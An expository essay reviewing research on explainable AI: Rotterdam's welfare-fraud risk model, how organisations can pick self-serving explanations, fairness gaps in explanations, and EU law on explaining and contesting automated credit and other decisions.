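$$\delta_i=\mathcal{D}(M,A_i,H_i,C_i)$$

Here *M* is the model, *A*<sub>i</sub> the tool, *H*<sub>i</sub> the person, *C*<sub>i</sub> the context and δ<sub>i</sub> one resulting interpretation. They do not give a formula for 𝒟, so the equation lists what an interpretation depends on but cannot be used to calculate one.

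Critics cite an example from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers grouped several features inside a neural network and labelled them "Michael Jordan". Some of those features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners, so the label partly reflected the researchers' own judgment.

The modest version of this view is well supported. LIME and SHAP can give the same applicant's late payments values of −1 and +1, and both are right because the two methods measure different things. The stronger version is harder to accept, because the bank's formula subtracts one point for every late payment whether or not anybody examines it.

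Morreale and colleagues propose judging competing explanations by giving more credence to those that different methods repeatedly reach. But methods that share a flaw can reach the same wrong explanation. The researchers describe their framework as mainly conceptual and have not yet tried it in a full empirical study.

### A fraud model in Rotterdam

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) test the critique much more concretely by studying a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud. The benefit, *bijstand*, supports people who can work but cannot find a job and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. Dutch law requires cities to re-examine recipients periodically, but no more than once every two years. Cities have traditionally selected recipients for examination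 at random, by expert judgement or after tips from other residents.

Rotterdam's model combined many decision trees to give each recipient a risk score. It used 315 inputs, including age, missed appointments and how many people the recipient shared costs with. In 2019, the city used it to start 22% of its fraud investigations. The Rotterdam Court of Audit reported in 2021 that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system and that the city had told recipients too little. The city retired the model that year.

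In 2023, journalists working with Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model. They found that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups far more often than expected. A likely cause was the training data, which came from cases that experts had picked for examination, so some groups may have been overrepresented.

Buszydlik and colleagues analysed the case with a method from system safety, a field of engineering that tries to prevent accidents by keeping a system's behaviour within safe limits. They mapped everyone involved in running the system day to day, including the consultants who interviewed recipients, the teams that selected and investigated them, and the staff who handled complaints. They then looked for ways control could fail. Someone might never take a necessary action, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long, or take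 an unsafe action.

This produced five hazards. For each, Buszydlik and colleagues asked what explainable AI could have done if every explanation had been faithful and meaningful.

| Hazard | What went wrong, or could have | What explanations could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Some inputs were subjective or had no clear link to fraud | Prompt officials to reconsider the inputs, but not settle which were legitimate |
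| Misread outputs | Staff could not follow the model well enough to correct its biases | Reveal parts of its logic and point out cases that need attention |
| Poor disclosure | The city did not tell people that a model had selected them | Nothing |
| Late complaints | People who depend on a benefit may be afraid to complain | Suggest ways to lower the risk score, and perhaps encourage complaints |
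| Repeated investigations | The model could select people again after an investigation had cleared them | Nothing useful |

They concluded that explainable AI could reasonably have mitigated only two of the five, apparently the misread outputs and the late complaints. Even for those two, the model's 315 inputs would have made explanation difficult. An official checking how the inputs worked in pairs would have had 49,455 pairs to consider, and pairs would not have captured the profile of a single mother, one of the groups the journalists examined, which combined about five inputs. When Buszydlik and colleagues tried a counterfactual method on the model, some of its explanations changed as many as 70 inputs at once, too many for anyone to act on.

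The remedies for the other hazards were mostly administrative. For example, before approving the model's selections, officials could have checked how often the city had already examined each person, to prevent repeated investigations.

The figure of two out of five depends on how the researchers divided up the hazards, and they accept that others might have reached slightly different conclusions. They worked only from published documents because the city declined an interview. Nobody tested explanations on Rotterdam's officials or benefit recipients, so the result is a reasoned judgement about what would have happened.

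Whether explainable AI could have helped also depends on how one defines it. It could have removed much of the hazard if the term includes disclosure, such as a letter with the sentence "A computer model selected you for this investigation", but it could not have helped if the term covers only methods that analyse a model.

Buszydlik and colleagues argue that an inherently interpretable model would not have eliminated the hazards either, since most people could not understand even a simple formula with 315 inputs. Such a formula, however, is not inherently interpretable in the sense used here. If the formula had only ten inputs, officials could have quickly spotted an inappropriate one, which would have helped with the poor data. But the city could still have kept the model secret from recipients or investigated the same people repeatedly. Since 78% of investigations did not start with the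 model, explaining it could not have shown most of the people under investigation why the city had chosen them.

### Which parts of the critique can researchers test?

In her blog post on explainable AI, Jessica Hullman complains that dozens of position papers have tried to say what the field lacks, but often too vaguely for researchers to know when they have fixed the problem. Advice to "consider the social context" is open to this objection, because a bank could interview its staff and customers for years without knowing whether it had done enough. The sociotechnical gap raises a similar problem, because if nobody can ever close it completely, critics can always find some of it left.

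Much of the critique can be made precise, however. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, error-revealing explanations raised an officer's correct decisions from 80 to 90. Suppose another bank forbids its officers to override the same model, which is right on 80 of the 100 applications. They will make 80 correct decisions with or without explanations. The same explanations therefore add ten correct decisions at the first bank and none at the second. An experiment could test this by varying both the explanations and the officers' freedom to override. If explanations improved decisions equally under every set of rules, the surroundings would matter less than the critics think.

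Researchers can test whether an explanation that works in one hospital works in another, whether staff change their habits after they start using a tool, and whether telling people about a model leads to more successful complaints. They can also use records to count how many refusals result from wrong data and how many from the model.

Other claims in the critique concern values. An experiment can measure how many more people would default if the bank lowered its cut-off, but not how many defaults are acceptable in order to give more people a loan. Experiments also can't settle which definition of fairness a court should adopt, or whether a city should use risk scores on people who depend on welfare. Barad's philosophy is a general view of knowledge and belongs to neither group. Its value for explainable AI will depend on whether it leads researchers to notice things they would otherwise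 miss.

Critics can also answer the charge of vagueness by questioning the demand for precision. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to state in advance how they will score decisions, but Selbst and colleagues warn that fixing the definition of a contested idea means taking sides, often without saying so. For example, a bank that scores its explanations by the defaults they prevent ignores the applicants it wrongly refused. Researchers can meet both demands by publishing the scoring rule, saying who chose it, and reporting how the results change under other rules.

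Some problems are in the model itself. In the earlier example of a network with a hidden deduction of two points for everyone in one district, the bank could have accurate records, a sensible cut-off and a helpful complaints office without anyone noticing the deduction. In Rotterdam, journalists were able to study the model's biases because they had its code, the model file and the training data. Of the dozens of European cities they had contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code.

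## Whose interests do explanations serve?

Rotterdam ran its fraud model and also decided how much to tell people about it. Most explanations likewise come from the organisation that would be held responsible for any faults they revealed. When an engineer explains a model to a colleague who is helping to repair it, both want to find the faults, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue has reason to hope she finds none.

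In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests are opposed. They accept that post-hoc explanations are useful in cooperative settings such as debugging and scientific research, but argue that in adversarial settings the giver's freedom to choose among explanations defeats the purpose of requiring one. For example, an applicant refused a loan needs a true explanation to contest the decision or do better next time. But for a complicated model, the question of how much each input contributed has many defensible answers and no single true one, so the bank can pick the answer that suits it.

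### Four explanations of one refusal

The imaginary bank has this freedom even with its simple formula. SHAP measures an applicant against a comparison group, which so far has been all applicants, but the bank could use one other person instead. Because the formula is linear, each input's contribution would then be the difference it makes between the two scores. The refused applicant earns 30,000 euros, has two late payments and scores 1. Each person in the table scores 3, so her contributions add up to −2 whichever of them the bank chooses.

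| Comparison applicant | Contribution of her income | Contribution of her late payments |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 euros, one late payment | −1 | −1 |
| 30,000 euros, no late payments | 0 | −2 |
| 50,000 euros, two late payments | −2 | 0 |
| 70,000 euros, four late payments | −4 | +2 |

The formula, her score and the refusal are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is always correct. If one of her late payments is a mistake in the records, correcting it would get her the loan. But if the bank compares her with the person who earns 50,000 euros, it can truthfully report that her late payments contributed nothing, which gives her little reason to check them. If it compares her with the person who earns 70,000 euros, her late payments even seem to have helped her.

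Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data on two groups of people. When they changed the comparison data from one group to both, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to another.

The bank can also choose the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on data about diabetes patients. The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant in German credit data. A bank worried about a discrimination claim could choose one that mentions only the length of the loan, without tampering with anything. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* warns that developers can also make a model look fair in its explanations while its decisions stay biased.

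These experiments show that whoever gives an explanation has some choice over which one to give, but not how often companies exploit that choice. The interests of a bank and an applicant are also only partly opposed, since the bank loses the interest on a good loan when it refuses someone because of a mistaken record. Their interests conflict more sharply if the explanation might expose discrimination. Bordt and colleagues add that people have an incentive to explain truthfully when they expect to keep dealing with someone who can check what they say. But a refused applicant usually gets one letter and cannot check it.

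### Explanations that prompt fewer complaints

A company could end up with self-serving explanations unintentionally, by testing several kinds on its customers and keeping the one they react to best. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argues that this kind of testing would favour explanations with little *denunciatory power*, the ability to reveal an unethical decision to the person receiving the explanation.

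The argument rests on an experiment in which 800 people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan. All received the details of a real woman from a credit dataset, whom the model would have accepted if she had been a man. For half of them, the model used gender, and gender appeared in the list of inputs. For the other half, it did not. Some people saw only the list of inputs, while others also saw a table of points for each input, a chart of Shapley values or two counterfactuals. According to the counterfactuals, the bank would have approved a loan of 3,000 to 4,000 euros instead of 1,500, or one lasting under 12 months instead of 26.

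With the Shapley values, people rated the sexist decision significantly less fair and less trustworthy than the other one. With the points table, 51% criticised the sexist decision and 35% the other. The counterfactuals made no significant difference on any measure. Among people who faced the sexist decision, 55% of those who saw only the list of inputs criticised it, compared with 38% of those who also saw counterfactuals. The counterfactuals may have drawn people's attention from gender to the size and length of the loan.

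The counterfactuals lacked denunciatory power because of how the experiment was set up. They covered only things a borrower can change, so their text was identical whether or not the decision was sexist. This weakness is still realistic, because developers often limit counterfactuals to changeable inputs to make them useful. The drop in criticism from 55% to 38% may have been due to chance, because it was the only significant result among twelve comparisons with the group that saw no explanation. No company took part, so the claim that businesses would select such explanations is a prediction about their incentives.

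Even the more revealing explanations worked better for some people than for others. Among people with higher education who saw the points table or Shapley values, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% the other one. Among those without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%, too close to count as a real difference.

### Harm without intent

In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) use the term "pitfalls" for harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended or expected. They distinguish these from dark patterns, which are designs meant to trick people into acting against their own interests. Explanations can also be dark patterns. For instance, *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a dishonest provider could exploit people's assumption that the model will stay the same. An applicant might spend a year following a bank's advice and then be assessed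 with a different formula.

The main example of a pitfall comes from an experiment in which three robots crossed a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically, but each explained its actions differently. One gave reasons in words, and another used words without reasons. The third displayed unlabelled numbers that estimated how good each possible action was. People with a background in AI found this third robot the hardest to understand but rated it as more intelligent, and many expected to find a use for the numbers later. People without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they could not understand the numbers.

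The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and did not expect this reaction. The experiment showed that people formed an unjustified impression, but not that they would have relied on the robot when it was wrong. If such pitfalls do cause harm, a ban on deceptive design would not prevent it, because the designers did not intend to deceive anyone. Someone has to test explanations on the people who will use them, and Ehsan and Riedl note that the effects may become visible only then.

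### Who gets the blame?

Explanations may also change whom people hold responsible for a bad decision. Supporters hope explanations will help trace the decision to the people who built or used the system. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations could instead divert blame from the developers.

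An explanation could shift some of the blame for a decision onto the system. People judge one another partly by the reasons they act on, so a system that presents reasons may seem to deserve blame. For example, a letter that reads "The model declined your application because of your late payments" leaves out the manager who chose the cut-off.

The applicant could also be blamed. Counterfactuals are supposed to give her some control over the result. If she fails to raise her income, a second refusal may look like her own fault, even if she never had a realistic way to earn more. The loan officer could be blamed instead, being closer to the decision than the developer and perhaps having been told to supervise the system.

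Lima and colleagues cite evidence for parts of this argument, such as the finding that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. But they do not test whether an explanation increases that blame or moves it to someone else. An experiment could show people the same harmful decision with and without an explanation, then ask who was responsible.

Judges who use COMPAS, the risk score whose fairness ProPublica disputed, find it riskier to depart from a high score than to follow it, according to a case study described in *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*. A judge who follows a high score can point to a scientific tool if anyone questions her. If she departs from it and the defendant commits another crime, she has to defend her own judgement. An explanation that mentions prior arrests gives her a convenient reason to follow the score, but it does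 not settle whether arrests should count or whether they partly reflect where the police patrol. The author calls the result "accountability washing". The sellers at SalesCorp had a similar incentive to defer, because they went through audits when they overrode the recommended price.

The COMPAS study was designed to develop a concept and did not measure how judges behave. Researchers could test the concept by comparing courts where judges must give written reasons for departing from the score with courts where they do not have to. If the concept holds, explanations should make judges follow the score more often, but mainly in courts that require written reasons.

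### Worse explanations for some groups

Even with an honest explainer and a fixed method, some people may get worse explanations than others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models that predicted people's incomes, bar exam results, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. For each group of people, they measured how closely the simple model used as an explanation matched the original. The average difference between groups reached 7%, and for some disadvantaged groups the match was as much as 21% worse than the overall average.

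An average can hide a difference in how well an explanation matches a model for different groups. Suppose an explanation matches a bank's model for 95% of 900 applicants from one group and 75% of 100 applicants from another. The overall figure is (855 + 75)/1,000 = 93%, which looks reassuring to anyone who does not check the groups separately.

Unequal errors can also make a biased model look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

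$$G_E-G_B=\bar e_1-\bar e_2$$

Here *G*<sub>B</sub> is the difference between two groups' approval rates under the original model *B*, and *G*<sub>E</sub> is the same difference under the explanation *E*. *ē*<sub>1</sub> and *ē*<sub>2</sub> are the explanation's average errors in each group, where an error is the explanation's output minus the model's. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the explanation's simple model approves 55% and 50%. The average errors are −5 points for men and +10 for women, so the gap changes by −5 − 10 = −15 points, from 20 to 5. An auditor who relied on the explanation would miss most of the original gap.

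Giving more weight to badly served groups when fitting the explanations reduced the differences but did not remove them. In a simulation, Balagopalan and colleagues also found that larger differences could lead to less accurate decisions about some groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found that disparities were more likely when the original model was complex and non-linear.

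Language models can add disparities when they put an explanation into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP values into written explanations of unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education. They gave the models the person's real protected characteristic, such as gender or race, none at all, or a false one with everything else unchanged.

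This design separated two causes of the differences between groups. First, certain facts in people's files led the language models to write plausible but false statements. These statements were more common for some groups because those facts were, even when the models were not given a person's group. Second, when the models were given the group, they explained less to groups that have historically faced discrimination, or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the protected characteristics removed most of the other differences, but neither was enough alone.

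In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) found that differences between groups in the length of explanations also depended on the language model, and were 5.9 times larger with Qwen3 32B than with LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda measured the texts, so the results do not establish that the people who received the worse explanations understood less or contested fewer decisions.

### Is unchecked power the cause?

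In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) argue that the field's failures to serve the public have a common cause. They start from four cases, based largely on their own work with doctors.

Ethical principles call for explanations that let the public and other non-specialists oversee AI, but most explanations in use serve engineers. In interviews with 12 people working on AI for social good in the Global South, many of those who used explanation methods said they did so mainly to get papers published.

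In the design case, heat maps that are easy to read on photographs of everyday objects confused neurosurgeons looking at brain scans. One surgeon compared it to asking what makes a car move. He wanted to hear "press the accelerator", but the map was like a picture of the dashboard with a little red on the accelerator and some more on various buttons.

Jin and colleagues object to scoring explanations by plausibility, as was done for 34% of the 181 evaluated methods in one review. They noticed the problem when a neurosurgeon, satisfied with an explanation, trusted a prediction that was wrong. Rewarding plausibility makes such mistakes more likely because it encourages explanations that look good whether or not the model is right.

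Researchers often present explainability as a trade-off against accuracy. In the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, heat maps added little to the benefit of the AI's predictions. Jin and colleagues looked at the individual decisions and found that doctors who changed their minds after seeing an explanation were as likely to switch to a wrong decision as to a right one. They concluded that explanations should aim to warn doctors when the AI might be wrong, which could improve both oversight and accuracy.

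All four cases depart from the ethical principles in ways that benefit the people who build AI. Jin and colleagues therefore blame an imbalance of power, defining power as the ability to have an effect despite opposition. In their account, unchecked power shapes which problems researchers study, what earns them rewards and what they take for granted, so the pattern does not depend on bad individuals.

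The cases are evidence that the field often neglects its intended users, but the claim that power is the cause is an inference. Cost could produce much the same pattern, since engineers are easier to recruit than neurosurgeons and scoring plausibility by computer is cheap. Jin and colleagues could reply that power also determines what researchers have the money to do. That may be true, but if every convenient habit counts as a sign of power, no evidence could count against the diagnosis. A more testable version would predict better explanations where users have more power, such as in hospitals whose doctors can veto a purchase.

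### What could constrain the explainer?

A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the method. If every bank had to use SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group, the refused applicant would get −1 and −1 whatever her bank preferred. Bordt and colleagues object that no choice of method or comparison is objectively correct, but a rule can be useful without being the only reasonable one. Accountants have several acceptable ways to value an ageing machine, but a company cannot switch between them whenever its profits look bad. The harder problem is that the bank could still train ten equally accurate models and use the one with the most flattering explanations.

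Outside examiners could submit test applications to the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, since the bank would be unlikely to choose explanations that exposed discrimination. She could still run explanation software with her own settings to decide what to test. John-Mathews suggests that developers could also plant an unethical decision and check whether people of different backgrounds notice it from the explanation. This would directly test denunciatory power, but a company would have little reason to do it unless required to. Lima and colleagues favour binding regulation for this reason, along with records of the human choices made at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its failures.

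Withholding explanations would also favour the powerful. A bank that gives no reasons does not have to choose a convenient comparison, and its customers have less to challenge. Even a self-serving explanation commits the bank to a claim that customers can check. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of 40,000 euros would have been enough, then refuses her at that income with the same record and the same model, she can show that the statement was false. Refused customers can also compare letters and, if the bank told one that two late payments contributed nothing and another that they were decisive, ask why it used different comparisons.

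## Can an explanation help someone overturn a decision?

A customer who catches the bank in a contradiction still has to get the decision changed, either through recourse or by contesting it. Recourse means steps a person can take to get a different decision, assuming the present one is correct. Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed. The refused applicant would be using recourse if she found a job paying 40,000 euros and applied again. But if one of her late payments is a mistake in the records, she could contest the refusal instead of finding a better job, because correcting the mistake would raise her score to 2, the bank's cut-off.

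Technical research has focused far more on recourse than on contesting decisions. European law, however, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions and treats explanation mainly as a way to help them do so.

### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

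Under Article 15, people can also obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them and, for these automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in recital 71, which is part of a preamble that guides interpretation but is not legally binding. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed.

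In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. When she asked how the assessment was made, the company told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

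The Court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. The company must do this even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She could also demand the credit profile that had led to the refusal, and an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

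The imaginary bank could probably meet this standard with two sentences stating its rule, its cut-off and her two inputs. A letter containing only two SHAP values of −1 would probably not meet it, because it wouldn't describe the rule or the cut-off.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that the woman could verify what it told her. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this objection must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

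### Newer rights for borrowers

Two more recent EU laws also deal with explanation. The table compares them with the GDPR.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and affects her significantly | Meaningful information about the logic, and in most cases human intervention and a chance to contest |
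| Consumer credit directive (2023/2225), Article 18(8) | Assessing her creditworthiness involves automated processing of her data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, and a chance to express her view |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, affects her significantly and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

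Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the directive applies more easily than the GDPR because it only requires automated processing to be involved. Under the GDPR, a lender could argue that an employee made the final decision. The Court of Justice had already weakened that argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, when it ruled that a credit score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

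The directive also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. This gives the applicant whose record wrongly shows a late payment an argument that doesn't depend on how the model works.

It is less clear whether borrowers can also use the AI Act. Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the directive displaces it for credit scoring. In contrast, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use and describes Article 86 as applying to high-risk systems. The words "to the extent" leave room for a middle position, in which an applicant whose lender explained only how it had assessed her might still be able to claim an explanation of the AI system's role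 in the procedure under Article 86.

### When should a challenge succeed?

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. They argued that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions as well as understand them, and so protect people better than the regulation did. The Court's suggestion about different data is similar.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König object that Wachter and colleagues never said when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. To answer that, Freiesleben and colleagues first set out what makes a decision wrong, judged by the decision-maker's own aims. They use this standard because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to reverse a decision if its own standards require it.

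A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. The *normatively correct* decision is therefore to approve exactly those people. ("Normative" here refers to the bank's aims, whether or not they are morally good.) But nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the bank settles for approving people whose chance of repaying is above some threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision follows from a person's true chance, given her true inputs. The *actual* decision follows from the model's estimate of that chance, given the inputs on record. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal,

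$$\begin{aligned}
\text{normatively correct:}\quad & d^*=y\\
\text{epistemically correct:}\quad & d(x)=1 \text{ if } p(x)>\tau, \text{ otherwise } 0\\
\text{actual:}\quad & \hat d(\tilde x)=1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x)>\tau, \text{ otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, *x* stands for her true inputs, *x̃* for the recorded ones, *p* for the true probability of repayment, *p̂* for the model's estimate and τ for the threshold.

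Suppose the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment. Of people who earn 30,000 euros, 93% repay if they have one late payment and 85% if they have two. An applicant with this income has one late payment, but the bank's records wrongly show two, so it refuses her. The epistemically correct decision was to approve her, because her true chance of repaying is 93%. Whether approval was also normatively correct depends on whether she would in fact have repaid. If she would have defaulted, as 7% of such applicants do, the bank's mistake saved it money.

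Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused her, but her true inputs warranted approval |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes the wrong decision about some possible applicant close to her |
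| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some possible applicant close to her, even if every decision is right |

Only the top two levels concern her own case. The bottom two are weak grounds for overturning the decision because almost every model makes some mistakes, and a mistake about someone similar doesn't show that the decision about her was wrong.

### Why explanations only reveal errors nearby

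Lawyers and philosophers have often suggested that people can find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money made approval more likely. The model is clearly flawed. The researchers had deliberately let it overfit its training data, and it was right about only 68% of applicants, whereas approving everyone would have been right about the 70% who were good risks.

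If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, either the model was wrong to refuse 1,344 or it would have been wrong to approve 1,382, but the applicant still can't tell which.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the explanation is accurate and the common-sense rule is sound. They use an artificial model with a single input *x* between 0 and 1. The true chance of repaying equals *x*, and the threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve everyone above 0.5. The model's estimate rises too fast and then falls:

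$$p(x)=x,\qquad \hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 2-2x & \text{if } x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The model therefore approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows how each kind of explanation can reveal a real mistake without undermining the decision it explains.

| Explanation | Sound rule that it conflicts with | What is actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: the model refuses someone at 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26 | These two similar applicants should get the same decision | The approval at 0.26. The refusal at 0.2 is correct |
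| LIME: near 0.6, a higher input lowers the estimate | A higher input should never lower the estimate | The estimates, such as 0.8 instead of 0.6. Every decision less than 0.1 away is correct |
| Anchor: the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, including someone at 0.55 | Anyone below 0.5 should be refused | Approvals below 0.5, such as at 0.49. The approval at 0.55 is correct |

The result for anchors needs a qualification, because the rule in the table does not apply to the person at 0.55. If a sound rule did apply to someone and required the opposite of what the model had decided, the decision about her would be wrong. Suppose everyone with a permanent job and no debts had a better than 90% chance of repaying. A refused applicant who met both conditions could then use that rule to show that the bank should have approved her, without needing the anchor.

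This limit is separate from the proofs about informative explanations, which concern how much an explanation reveals about a model. An applicant who knew the bank's entire model still wouldn't know whether its decision about her was correct, because that depends on facts about her and about how borrowers behave.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look beyond explanation methods, and identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to change its mind.

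A decision may be based on incorrect inputs. For example, an employment status may be out of date, a credit history may list the same debt twice, or a court record may belong to someone with the same name. If a loan applicant proves that her recorded inputs are wrong, and the model gives a different decision for the correct ones, the bank can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. The applicant with the mistaken late payment is in this position. A counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment might lead her to check the record, but it would not show that the record was wrong. For that she needs evidence such as a bank statement showing that she paid on time.

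She could also find the mistake without any explanation, by asking to see her data. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the opening words of Article 15(1) let people check whether their data are correct, separately from the right to an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues want her to have what-if access, which would let her submit a limited number of altered applications to the model and see whether a correction would change the decision.

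**Overruling evidence** consists of relevant facts that are not among the model's inputs. A student whose work is flagged by a cheating-detection program can show her professor drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The refused applicant might show that she has 50,000 euros in savings, which the bank's formula doesn't include. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses extra evidence as well as possible can expect to make no more normatively incorrect decisions than before, and usually fewer.

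The proof assumes that the bank knows how the new evidence affects the chance of repayment. A bank that has never recorded savings has no data on how they affect repayment, so the applicant has to persuade it, and the two sides may negotiate. Evidence also can't correct every wrong refusal. For example, an applicant whose finances all point to default might win the lottery next month and repay in full.

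**Predictive multiplicity.** Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve her. If she ought to get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if not, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In symbols,

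$$\Pr(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\ \Pr(\hat d=0)\}$$

where the probabilities are taken over the arbitrary choices made in training.

The 40% measures how unreliable the bank's way of choosing a model is for someone like her, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. Suppose 99 of the 100 models would approve her and the bank happens to use the one that refuses. The formula then gives a minimum of only 1%, although she has a much stronger case than with a 60–40 split. All 100 models could also give the same wrong answer, for instance because they learned from the same faulty records. Disagreement among models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a 60–40 split in favour of refusal does not oblige the bank to approve.

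According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all this evidence. Their case is strongest for the applicant's own data. Her right to express her point of view plausibly lets her submit new facts, although it does not oblige the bank to accept them. What-if access has less support, because the Court referred to telling people how different data would have changed the result but did not say they could choose which data to try. For predictive multiplicity, the argument relies mainly on a passage in recital 71 about reducing the risk of errors.

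They acknowledge that all this could be expensive. A bank would have to train many models that each met its fairness standards, and what-if access might reveal its trade secrets. They reply that a right to contest means little without evidence, and that an organisation that can't supply it should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that both sides want the right answer. A bank wants to find creditworthy people it refused by mistake, but where interests are opposed, someone else may have to supply the evidence or mediate.

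### When a counterfactual can be enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals as companies now use them, but see a larger role for them. They distinguish an *overturn standard*, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision, from a *triggering standard*, which requires only evidence of a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. They adopt the triggering standard, which an error in a similar case could sometimes meet. For example, an applicant who learned that she would have got the loan if she had asked for more money would have good reason to demand that someone review her file.

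The two papers differ more deeply over discrimination. Suppose a model uses race, and race predicts default in the bank's data because of past injustice. A refusal could then be epistemically correct by Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, which deliberately leaves ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote argue that a job applicant can have sufficient grounds to demand that an employer revoke its decision if a counterfactual shows that she would have got an interview if she were white. Such a counterfactual comes close to meeting even the overturn standard, because it shows what the applicant would have received if the model had ignored her race.

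In other cases, a counterfactual is only one step in the argument. Kyle Behm, the job applicant whose "red" personality test Vredenburgh discusses, has bipolar disorder. To challenge his rejection, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his condition caused the bad result and was irrelevant to the job. His earlier job reports helped show that it was irrelevant. Another applicant with the same result and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

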